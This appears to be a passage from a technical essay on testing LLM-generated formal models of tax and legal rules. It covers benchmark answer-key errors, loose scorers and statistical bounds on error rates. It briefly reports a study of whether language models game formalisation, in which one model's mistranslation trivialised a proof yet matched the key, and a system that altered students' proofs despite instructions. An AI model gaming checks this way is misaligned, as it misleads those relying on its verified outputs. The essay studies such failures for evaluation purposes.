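These problems matter most where builders rely mainly on passing test cases. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system for applying written rules. Experts may review the rules, but the main condition for deployment is that the rules pass the experts' test cases.

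### An audit of nine benchmarks

Several of the clearest examples come from Xiao and Cai, whose audit also found the conflicting labels in PolicyGuardBench. They chose nine public benchmarks that test decisions under written rules and whose data or code they could inspect. They reran reference programs, searched for identical questions with different answers, and fed invented answers to the scoring programs. For each defect, they give a specific case or program trace and explain how the defect affects the evaluation.

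Language models helped compare the cases with the rules, and no legal or tax expert checked the results. Some checks covered every record in a benchmark, while others covered only a few selected records. The findings therefore show how errors survive testing, but not how common they are.

### Mistakes in the answer key

One of the nine benchmarks, RuleArena, includes 300 tax cases. On the tax form, people subtract their credits from their tax and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the answer key did not replace negative results with zero. In one case the tax is $7,102 and the credits are $8,192, so the program used −$1,090 instead of zero. The person's other taxes exceed their payments by $703, so they owe $703, but the key lists a refund of $387.

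When Xiao and Cai restored the zero floor and changed nothing else, 27 of the 300 answers changed. A formal model that had the same omission and otherwise agreed with the key would have passed all 300 cases, and the rule of three would have put its error rate below 1%. By the corrected key, it would have been wrong in 9% of them. Any model with a perfect score against the original key is wrong in at least those 27 cases.

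A model with the floor would have failed those 27 cases. If its builders had then changed it until every answer matched, as Law&Order does with its repair set, they would have introduced the fault into a correct program.

An answer can also match a wrong key by making a different error of the same size. Xiao and Cai rescored the answers of three language models with the corrected key, and the number accepted rose by 15 to 25 for each model. But one answer from Claude Haiku 5.5 had matched only the original key. That key had carried a negative subtotal forward, while Haiku had refunded an extra $2,243 of child credit, which happened to equal the key's error.

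Rerunning the program that generated the key won't find this kind of mistake. OpenExempt, another of the nine, covers how much property a bankrupt person can protect from creditors. Arizona lets each person protect $15,000 of the value of one vehicle, and spouses may combine their allowances. Under the benchmark's own notes, a married couple can protect $30,000 of their $48,900 car, but the key gives $15,000 because the program applies each exemption only once. Xiao and Cai reran the program on 300 records and reproduced every published answer, including the $15,000.

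Sometimes the right answer to a test case depends on what the answer key is for. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) used strict logic to relabel 400 examples from a benchmark that asks whether a statement follows from a confidentiality agreement, contradicts it or does neither. They report changing 109 labels. In 71 of these, a statement originally labelled as following from the agreement lost that label, usually because it depended on something a lawyer would assume but the text doesn't state. Two annotators using the strict definitions agreed on only 81% of the labels, and a logician settled the rest. A perfect score against either set of labels would partly show that the model applied the same standard as those labels.

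Language models can help find mistakes in an answer key, but people still have to check the results. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested two models on formal mathematics benchmarks. The models caught most of the defective statements but also flagged many sound ones. They were better at spotting explicit mismatches, such as a wrong definition, than at judging whether a formal statement kept the meaning of the original.

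### Right answers from wrong rules

DeonticBench, also in the audit, contains tax cases from the SARA dataset, each with a reference program. In one case, the taxpayer, Alice, supports her father Bob, who lives with her and has no income. The statute allows her an exemption of $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for each dependent, so her exemptions total $4,000.

The program has no exemption for the taxpayer. It also has two separate ways to establish that Bob is a dependent, and it adds $2,000 for each. The two errors cancel, so the program reaches $4,000 and the correct tax of $25,055. With a different number of dependents they would not. If the program establishes every dependent twice, its total is right only for people who have exactly one:

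| Dependents | Correct exemptions | Program's exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 1 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| 3 | $8,000 | $12,000 |

Errors that cancel out are also hard to fix one at a time. When Xiao and Cai removed only the double counting, the exemption fell to $2,000 and the tax rose to an incorrect $25,675. An automatic repair loop that kept a change only if the case still passed would have rejected this correction.

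Xiao and Cai found discrepancies in 20 of the 618 reference programs they screened, although the benchmark's scoring rule accepts the output of all 618. They found 13 of the 20 only by comparing the code with the rules or changing the inputs. Each program belongs to a single case, so its faults do little harm until someone reuses it, for example as training data or as a general tax calculator.

Translations of ordinary sentences into logic can have the same problem. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave 303 reasoning problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two language models from 2025. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Answering it requires a rule that connects Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to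 the last Olympics, which made the conclusion trivial, and its answer matched the key. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully but couldn't complete the proof without assuming the conclusion, and answered "uncertain", which is wrong according to the key.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic attempt to cheat when a language model wrote the translation and the proof together. But they warn that correct answers may hide other bad translations, because the language model they used as a judge missed the one about Tokyo.

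In their contract experiments, Wang and colleagues had language models translate each contract and statement into logic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 83.0% of the labels right when the model itself reported the solver's verdict, but only 74.5% when a real solver ran on the formulas. Many of the extra correct answers therefore can't have come from the formulas. Anyone who deployed the formulas because of the higher score would be relying on a number that doesn't measure how accurate the formulas are.

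A correct answer from a wrong rule doesn't by itself invalidate the statistical argument, because the error rate counts only wrong answers, and Alice's tax is right. If a tester draws taxpayers at random, the sample will include people with no dependents or with two, in proportion to their numbers, and the program will fail on them. The rule of three therefore needs no correction. The result can mislead if someone chose the cases and most of them have one dependent, or if people later use the program on a different population.

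### What the comparison leaves out

The weakest test checks only whether the program runs. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) examines language models' failed first attempts at writing formal specifications. In one set of constraint problems, 39.1% of the failed attempts ran and produced a result from an incorrect formal model. In a set of planning problems, every failed attempt by the two hosted language models ran cleanly.

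A yes-or-no question checks more than that, but it can still miss a great deal. Another DeonticBench program answers whether Alice and her husband, with a taxable income of $42,876, owe $7,208. The statute charges $5,535 plus 28% of income above $36,900 in their bracket, which comes to $7,208, so the answer is yes. The program agrees. But its author left out the lower income limits of the next two brackets, so the program applies those as well:

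5,535 + 0.28 × (42,876 − 36,900) = 7,208
20,165 + 0.31 × (42,876 − 89,150) = 5,820
35,928.50 + 0.36 × (42,876 − 140,000) = 964

The program is written in Prolog, a language in which a query can have several answers, and it would confirm any of these three amounts. The test checked only one of them. A query for every amount the program could derive would have made the fault obvious.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses a similar check on mathematics problems that have a unique answer. If a prover can prove two different answers from the same kind of formal statement, something is wrong with the translation. This check flagged 1.8% of problems translated by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two judges examined flagged statements and initially agreed that 83.1% were unfaithful to the original problem. The check can't find translations whose only provable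 answer is wrong.

A solver that reports only whether a set of conditions can all be true together can miss an error in those conditions. Someone who writes "income below $500,000" instead of "income above $500,000" has reversed the rule, but the solver returns the same result for both because a person could satisfy either condition. To measure how much these yes-or-no results leave out, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, collected 950 translations by language models. Of these, 260 gave the same result as a reference translation without being logically equivalent to it.

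Singh and colleagues scored each method of separating equivalent from non-equivalent translations by how often it ranks a random equivalent translation above a random non-equivalent one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5. The solver's result also scores exactly 0.5, because it is the same for both groups and every comparison is a tie. A language model they trained to read the problem and the translation scored 0.961. Their measure treats one reference translation as correct. On a set of disputed translations, the trained model scored 0.679 at predicting a panel's view of the intended meaning, while an ordinary language-model judge scored 0.778.

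An amount is harder to match by luck than a yes or no, unless the comparison is loose. LegalBench's scoring program accepts a tax within about 10% of the answer key. If Alice gets only one exemption, the result is $25,675, which is within 2.5% of the correct tax and would pass. The program also deletes decimal points before comparing, so when the key is $259,487, it accepts $2,594.87 and rejects $259,487.00. After Xiao and Cai corrected the scorer, the number of accepted answers from each of three language models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. People are likely to investigate scores that low, but wrongly accepted answers give no such warning.

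A comparison can also skip part of the answer. In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office tasks, an AI agent has to tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether it fits a $10,000 budget. Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the expected totals but all three budget decisions reversed, and the evaluator gave full marks. When they instead changed one total by a dollar, the score fell to a quarter of full marks. In WorkArena++, another benchmark of office work, one task allows at most an hour between scheduled requests, but the evaluator accepts gaps of up to 24 hours.

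Comparing every intermediate value catches errors that a correct total hides. A key that listed Alice's exemptions by person would show $2,000 each for Alice and Bob, while the program would show nothing for Alice and $4,000 for Bob. Intermediate values matter especially where a rule has a floor or a cap. In one RuleArena answer, the Gemma 4 language model added up five credits as $8,841 when they came to $7,841. The tax before credits was $6,382, so the tax after credits was zero either way and the final answer was right. A test of the total credits would have caught the error. Han and colleagues' repair loop compares every cell this way, although somebody has to supply a correct value for each one.

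### Correcting the bound for missed errors

If a test sometimes misses a wrong answer, the 95% upper bound has to rise. Let p be the model's error rate and d the probability that the test notices when an answer is wrong. A random case then produces a recorded failure with probability p × d, and so

P(n recorded passes) = (1 − p × d)^n.

This is the earlier formula with p × d in place of p, so the bound on p × d is about 3/n, and the bound on p is

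p = 3 / (n × d), approximately.

| d | Bound after 51 passes | Bound after 300 passes | Passes needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 9.9% | 2,995 |

A value of 0.5 is easy to reach. Suppose a test checks only whether someone's tax is above $7,000. A wrong amount will pass if it is on the same side of $7,000 as the right one, and half of all wrong amounts could easily meet that condition.

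Language models that judge translations can do much worse. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), two small language models accepted over 96% of the correct translations into logic but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of the incorrect ones. If a judge with the 10.5% rejection rate approved all 51 translations drawn at random from a system's output, the upper bound on the share of wrong translations would be 54%. With the 4.8% rate, the formula gives more than 100%, so 51 approvals would set no limit.

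The correction applies to wrong answers that a loose comparison or a tired reader might let through. Right answers reached by wrong rules don't need it, since they aren't errors in the output. The bound also remains valid if the test sometimes rejects a correct answer, because that only makes a perfect score rarer.

The right value of d depends on the kinds of error this model makes. A test might catch 99% of arithmetic slips and 10% of misread exceptions. The right d is an average of these rates, weighted by how often each kind of error would occur in use. After a perfect score, nobody knows the weights, so the cautious choice is the lowest d for any kind of error the model could plausibly contain.

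A tester can estimate d by submitting answers known to be wrong, much as Xiao and Cai did with the budget replies. If the test rejects 40 of 50, d is roughly 0.8 for errors of that kind. But invented errors may be easier to notice than real ones. Repeating the same comparison also won't reveal errors it missed the first time.

For some errors d is zero, and more cases from the same source don't help. If the key has the same missing zero floor as the model, every affected case passes. The formula then bounds only the other errors, and the total is

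error rate ≤ 3 / (n × d) + the share of situations affected by errors the test cannot notice.

The test results give no information about the last term. In the RuleArena example it was 9%.

### When the model and the key share a mistake

A model and its key are likely to share mistakes if the same author produced both. Suppose a reader misunderstands 5% of the clauses in a statute, and anyone who misunderstands a given clause does so in the same way. If a second reader with the same failure rate writes the key independently, the key will repeat a given mistake in the model only 5% of the time, so d is 0.95. If the same language model writes both and misreads the same clauses each time, d is zero for those mistakes, and even a thousand passes would show only that the language model is consistent in how it reads those clauses.

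Two people can also misread a confusing clause in the same way. An accountant might make the same rounding mistake as GPT-6's code for the tips deduction, because the car-loan deduction on the same form does round up. If she wrote the answer key, the code's wrong answer would match hers and pass. Agreement between separately written formal models is weaker evidence of correctness for the same reason.

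Language models may be especially prone to this when a text is unusual. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (18%). In many of those 22, the system had corrected a small mistake despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. Tax law contains many provisions that look like mistakes but aren't. If a language model "corrects" one while writing the rules, it may do so again while writing the test cases.

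Asking the same language model several times helps only partly. On Singh and colleagues' 950 translations, a vote among five attempts scored 0.863, well above guessing but well below the trained checker. On a smaller set of 488, translating the formal version back into English and comparing it with the original scored only 0.578.

People may also fail to read the test results carefully. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a small experiment in which a January 2024 version of GPT-4 wrote both the rules and the tests. One rule was that people who are blond or not wearing a tie ought to leave the room. Because of a programming mistake, GPT-4's check returned "true" for everybody. This was correct for three of the four people in its tests. The fourth wore a tie and wasn't blond, so her result was wrong, but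 neither GPT-4 nor Wiles noticed.

In another test, GPT-4 wrote in a comment that a secretary should have no obligation, but its code gave her one. They both missed that too. Three of the four translations had errors that Wiles discovered only while preparing the paper. Current language models translate far better. A program that compared each output with its expected answer would have caught the error in the secretary's case, unless GPT-4 had also written the wrong expected answer.

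## Why testing alone cannot show very low error rates

Suppose every premise of the statistical argument holds, so that the cases are random and independent, nobody has fitted the model to them, and every pass is a correct answer. Lowering the 95% upper bound on the error rate to 1% then takes about 300 passes, which is practical. But some systems have to fail far less often than that, and the number of passes needed soon exceeds what people can collect.

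The best-known example comes from aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight for civil airliners. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because with 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the requirement still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

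Officially, the figure excluded software faults because, according to the industry's guidelines, no available method could estimate their probability with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini replied that if the figure comes from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it has to cover failures from every cause, including design mistakes.

### Once in a billion hours

In the same year, two NASA engineers made much the same case. They were Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The argument of the two papers runs as follows:

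1. Some software may fail at most about once in a billion hours, and engineers should show this before anyone depends on it.
2. If they know only that the software has run for some time without failing, there is about an even chance that it will run for as long again.
3. Nobody can test software for a billion hours.
4. Other ways of estimating the failure rate need similar amounts of testing, or depend on assumptions that only similar amounts of testing could confirm.

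Therefore, engineers cannot show that the software is good enough, even if it is.

Littlewood and Strigini derive the even chance in the second step with Bayes' theorem. Let λ be the number of failures per hour. Software with failure rate λ runs for t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt). Someone who knows almost nothing about the software might start by treating every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the updated probability density for λ is t₀ × e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over this density gives

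chance of t more hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Software that has run for some time without a failure has an even chance of surviving for the same time again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of surviving another million is only about 1 in 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. For worked cases, the uniform prior gives nearly the same result, so a model that has passed every case so far has close to an even chance of passing as many again.

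Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about their software. They also worked out what an engineer would have to believe beforehand for a short test to be enough. In one of their examples, the target is a 50% chance that the software will run for a million hours without failing, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. To reach that target, the engineer must already believe the chance is 46%. Passing the test raises it to 50%, so the engineer had nearly all of the final confidence before the test began.

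Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli's example is slightly stricter, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems, and that a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

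### Extrapolating from earlier repairs

Engineers can also look at how fast a program improves as they repair it. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the times between successive failures and estimates the current failure rate from the curve. The estimate uses information from every earlier failure, so it could in principle replace some of the testing.

Littlewood and Strigini consider such models accurate in many cases, but only for modest targets and only if engineers compare several models against the data. In the results they show from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times. Each improvement therefore required proportionally more testing than the one before.

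Faults that cause frequent failures usually show up first. Once programmers have removed them, the remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one lowers the error rate less. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In a tax program, a mistake that affects one return in 500 will probably turn up within the first thousand or so random cases, while one that affects one return in a million probably won't.

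Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test and repair six experimental programs until they reached a target failure rate. In one of them, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. They assumed that each repair would continue to divide the failure rate by about four. The program would then need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

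Even these figures assume that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can add a new fault worse than the old one. To be confident that it hasn't, engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, which is the test the growth model was supposed to replace.

### Several versions of one program

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. With three versions, the system gives a wrong answer only if at least two of them are wrong about the same input. If each version has error rate p and their errors are independent, the probability of this is

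3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² when p is small.

If three versions of a tax model erred independently, and each was wrong on one return in 1,000, at least two would be wrong on the same return about three times in a million. A few thousand tests of each version would then seem to support a claim of such a low error rate, which would otherwise take about a million tests.

The whole saving depends on the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but failed together much more often than independent versions would have. Teams that never speak to each other can still find the same inputs difficult. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably harder than average, so the other versions are more likely to fail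 on it too.

Using several versions can still make a system better, but it is hard to show how much better. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely contain no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate of about three in ten billion hours, which is hundreds of times too low. The only direct way to rule out this mistake is to measure the rate of joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Experiments can therefore disprove independence, but they cannot establish enough of it to support a claim of a very low failure rate.

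Having three language models formalise the same statute and taking the majority answer would remove many careless mistakes, but not a misreading that all three share. A test of a few thousand returns couldn't show that such misreadings affect fewer than one return in a million.

### The cost in worked cases

Tax models have an advantage over flight software because they receive fewer inputs. Flight software may process ten inputs a second, which gives it 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour flight, while a household files one tax return a year. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their target falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They set aside systems with such infrequent inputs, which include tax programs, because their paper is about real-time control.

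Running the tests can take very little time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports that an automated set-up tested a control algorithm already in service at 320 cases a second on one processor core. He calculates that 4.61 million passes are enough to claim a failure rate of one in a million with 99% confidence, which would take about four hours at that speed.

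But the tests also needed the right answer to each case, which came from a formal specification that a computer could run. Running the specification took most of the computing time, and the algorithm alone could process about a million cases a second. Tax law has no official program of this kind. If there were one that everybody trusted, people could use it instead of writing another model.

For a tax model, somebody has to work out the answer to each test case from the law. Suppose an expert takes one hour for each case and works 2,000 hours a year. The table shows how long the expert would take to reach each 95% upper bound on the error rate if the model passes every case. The last column shows the number of wrong returns a year at that error rate if people file 143 million returns, as they did in the US in 2010.

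| 95% upper bound | Passes needed | Expert time | Wrong returns a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 months | 1.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 years | 143,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 years | 14,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1,500 years | 143 |

A team of 100 experts could finish the testing in the last row in 15 years, but Congress would have changed the law by then. A tax agency or a large software company could do the testing in the second row.

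The other premises also become harder to satisfy as the target falls. If the experts get one case in 1,000 wrong, a perfect model will disagree with them about 3,000 times in three million cases, and somebody will have to settle each disagreement. If the model and the experts make the same mistake in one case in 100,000, those cases will pass, and the true error rate will be at least ten times the stated bound. The same is true if the model is always wrong about a kind of household that makes up one in 100,000 of the population and is missing from the sample. With 300 cases, mistakes this rare make no practical difference.

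Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster, cheaper computers let engineers simulate far more testing than before, so doubts about the simulator and the answers now limited their claims more than the number of tests did. Littlewood and Strigini still thought their original message was right. Requirements had also become stricter, from a failure probability of one in ten million for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant to one in a billion for a proposed new reactor.

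They also clarified that each kind of evidence can support reliability claims only up to a limit, which depends on the system and on how much testing its builders can do. Other writers had commonly misread them as setting a fixed limit on what anyone can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

### Combining the tests with other evidence

Very reliable software does exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention US telephone switches that reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large failure in January 1990. The evidence came from many switches that had been running for a long time. The main reply to the infeasibility argument is that builders may have good reasons to trust a system before it has such a record. The system may be very simple, they may have proved parts of it correct, or the same team may have built similar systems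 that never failed.

Bayes' theorem can combine such reasons with the test results, but few experts could honestly give a prior probability for every possible error rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, an expert states only one or two beliefs about the error rate, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that agrees with them.

The simplest version uses a single number, t, the prior probability that the model has no faults. With probability 1 − t, the model has some error rate above zero, which the tester doesn't have to specify. The tester wants to know how confident to be, after n passes, that the error rate is below some limit p.

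A model without faults passes every case. A model with error rate x passes all n with probability (1 − x)^n. To find the least favourable prior, consider where the remaining probability, 1 − t, could lie:

- If some of it lies below p, it counts in the model's favour, because those error rates meet the target.
- If some of it lies far above p, it soon stops mattering, because a model that bad would almost certainly have failed a case.
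- It does the most damage at p itself, where the model just misses the target and has the best chance of passing anyway.

Placing all of it at p and applying Bayes' theorem gives

confidence that the error rate is below p ≥ t / (t + (1 − t) × (1 − p)^n).

This is a special case of a theorem in Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. For a limit of 1% and 300 passes, (1 − p)^n is 0.049. If t is 0.5, the confidence is at least 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.049), or 95%. If t is 0.1, this lower bound is only 69%. The next table gives more values for the same limit.

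| Prior probability of no faults (t) | Confidence after 51 passes | Confidence after 300 passes | Passes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7% | 17% | 751 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 69% | 512 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 95% | 293 |
| 0.9 | 94% | 99.5% | 75 |

Unlike the rule of three, this method gives a probability for the particular model under test. It doesn't always require more passes. Someone who is already 90% sure that the model has no faults needs only 75, while the rule of three requires 299 regardless of prior belief.

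For very low error rates, however, even someone with a strong prior needs a very large number of tests. With a limit of one in a million, every number in the last column grows about ten thousandfold. Someone with 90% prior confidence still needs about 750,000 passes to reach 95%, which would take about 370 working years at an hour per test. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with self-driving cars. The RAND Corporation had calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. When Zhao and colleagues assumed 90% prior confidence that the car was already 100 times safer than human drivers, the distance fell to 69 million miles. With 10% prior confidence, it rose to 476 million.

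### How much the prior has to contain

The results depend heavily on which beliefs the expert states. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000 and states no other beliefs. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the probability that it fails on the next demand is just over 1%, about 20 times the one-in-2,000 rate.

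A few tests remove most of that doubt, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. After 50 passes, the worst-case probability drops from 1.05% to 0.057%. But it can never drop below 0.05%, or one in 2,000, however many tests follow. The expert said only that the rate was probably below one in 2,000, so the least favourable prior places all of the expert's 99% confidence at exactly that rate.

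Bishop and colleagues then let the expert add a belief that the system might have no faults. With this belief, even a weak one, the worst-case probability of failure keeps falling towards zero as the system passes more tests. They think experts will find this belief easier to defend than one about some tiny failure rate. An expert can argue that a system is so simple, and so thoroughly checked, that it may have no faults. It's much harder to argue that a system is too complicated to be free of faults but will almost never fail.

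In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many demands a system must handle without failure to support three claims about its future. Under the uniform prior, which contains very little information, 4,602 demands are enough for each claim.

| Claim | Uniform prior | Conservative inference |
|---|---|---|
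| 99.0% chance of surviving the next 46 demands | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 90.2% chance of surviving the next 500 demands | 4,602 | 49,322 |
| 82.2% chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands | 4,602 | 51,882 |

The conservative figures come from a prior that divides the possible failure rates into three ranges, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad took the probability of each range from the uniform prior, which puts 99.99% of the probability above one in 10,000, so their assessor starts out almost certain that the system fails more often than that. The boundaries are not targets, so the table doesn't give the number of demands needed to show a failure rate of one in 10,000.

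The uniform prior spreads this 99.99% over all the higher failure rates, most of which would soon cause a failure in testing, whereas the least favourable prior puts all of it on a single rate. For the first claim, that rate is about one in 4,200, low enough that the system could pass thousands of tests but high enough to make the claim false. The tenfold increase therefore comes from this assessor leaving the shape of the prior open. Assessors with good evidence for more confidence in the system would need fewer demands.

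### The probability of perfection

If engineers can defend a belief that a system has no faults, they can also use that belief in another way. At Sizewell B, either of two systems can shut down the reactor on its own in an emergency. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary system is much simpler and does not depend on software.

According to Bishop and colleagues, the original plan required the primary system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts couldn't agree that the system's careful development, analysis and tests gave enough confidence in this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted that figure, and later tests supported it.

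Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed this case into a general method. They call a system perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters, however long people use it. It may still have harmless defects. Suppose that the complicated system, A, fails on a random demand with probability a, and that the simple system, B, has probability b of being imperfect. Then

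probability that both fail on a random demand ≤ a × b.

Multiplying the two failure rates would be a mistake, because a demand that makes A fail is probably a difficult one, so B is more likely to fail too. But whether B is perfect, meaning free of serious faults, doesn't depend on which demand arrives. The formula is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If a is one in 1,000 and b is one in 100, both systems fail on at most one demand in 100,000, and supporting that figure doesn't require hundreds of thousands of tests.

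A similar arrangement could protect a formal model. A few lines of code could check each deduction for state and local taxes and send the return to a person if the deduction is more than the taxpayer paid or more than $40,000, the basic limit for 2025. Such a checker is so simple that it may well be perfect. But it would miss wrong deductions within those limits, such as a deduction of $40,000 for someone with an income of $700,000, who should get $10,000. A checker that caught every wrong deduction would have to contain the whole rule, so it would be harder to claim that it was perfect.

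The formula also treats a and b as known numbers, but assessors have only opinions about them, and these opinions are usually linked. For example, an assessor who learns that the engineers misunderstood one requirement may lose confidence in both systems. Littlewood and Rushby show that assessors can still reach a conservative figure under plausible assumptions, but they must provide three estimates instead of two.

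### Where the prior could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks, and finding what fraction of them turned out to have no faults after long use. For a formal model of a statute, these would be models of other statutes, translated by the same method, reviewed in the same way and then used for years. GPT-6 came out in September 2026, so no program it has written can have such a record yet.

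In Han and colleagues' comparison of 50 cells from Claude Opus 5.5's tax program, six were faulty, so a rough but reasonable prior probability that another cell from the program is correct is about 88%. With t at 0.88, a cell must pass 95 random cases before we can be 95% confident that it is wrong less than 1% of the time. Running that many cases is practical for one box on a tax form.

The prior for the whole program is far lower than for a single cell. The program has 1,019 generated cells, and if each independently had an 88% chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be practically zero. Even at 99.9% per cell, it would be only 36%. A better language model, human review and proofs can all raise the probability for each cell, but in a large program that probability has to be extremely high before anyone can seriously suggest that the program has no faults.

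For large programs, assessors can replace the belief in no faults with a belief that the error rate is below some small value, ε. If they hold that belief with probability t, the formula for any limit p above ε becomes

confidence ≥ t(1 − ε)^n / (t(1 − ε)^n + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n).

Suppose someone is 50% sure before testing that a program's error rate is below 0.1%. After the program passes 300 tests, they can be 94% sure that the rate is below 1%. But Zhao and colleagues point out that no amount of testing will support a limit below 0.1%, for the same reason that Bishop and colleagues' expert could never get below one in 2,000.

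Proof can supply part of the prior, but Littlewood and Strigini caution that the proof itself may contain an error, though they expected better tools to reduce this problem. They also caution that a proof applies to a formal description, which may not match the real world. For tax law, somebody still has to decide whether the formal rule means the same thing as the statute.

When the law changes each year, last year's confidence in the model may carry over only in part. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident, enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers, and then gets new software. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If they are 99% sure, the new version has to drive about 19 million more miles. If they are only 80% sure, it has to drive about 170 million. That is more than the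 old version needed, because the assessors are now relying on a comparison with the old version and have no strong prior about the new one itself.

Models of physical systems need a different kind of prior, because hardly any of them are exactly right. The usual formula for the period of a pendulum leaves out the size of the swing, so it is always slightly wrong and can only be correct within a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, it is correct for every swing up to about 23 degrees either side of vertical. Physicists know this from theory before they take any measurements. They also know that the error grows smoothly with the angle, so they can use a few good measurements to estimate it at all the angles in between.

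Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers rely on this kind of continuity when they build a bridge or an engine to withstand more stress than it will meet. Engineers can't rely on it for software, because software failures come from particular combinations of inputs rather than from too much of one thing. Statutes lack this continuity too. A widow who sells her home 23 months after her husband's death can have a limit twice as high as one who sells after 25 months. A program that implements a physical formula can also have faults of this kind, and the theory behind the formula gives no information about them.

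### The weakest number in the argument

t is arguably the least reliable number in the calculation. Testers can count passes, but t is someone's opinion, and the people who know the model best are often those who built it. Lowering t from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the confidence after 300 passes from 95% to 69%, and two honest experts could easily disagree about t by that much.

A good track record supports less than people expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method of building software that has succeeded n times out of n. For someone with no other information, the probability that it succeeds next time is

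(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten successes, the probability that the next product is good enough is only 92%. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody has confirmed that the old ones were successes, which takes years of use when the failure rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have often made strong claims for particular methods on little evidence.

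When they looked back in 2011, tools for proving properties of software had improved, but still nobody was collecting figures on how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false. They also thought that industry standards drew the wrong conclusion from careful development and proof. These are evidence that a program may have no faults at all, but standards often treat them as evidence that a program with faults fails less than once in a given number of hours.

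A single failure also reduces t to zero, since a model that has failed has a fault. If the builders have no other prior belief about the model, the worst-case confidence drops to zero too. They can repair the model and choose a new t, but it should probably be lower because their earlier belief was wrong. They also shouldn't count the same evidence twice. If they believe the model has no faults because it passed the 51 held-out returns, they can't use that belief as their prior and then update it on the same 51 passes.

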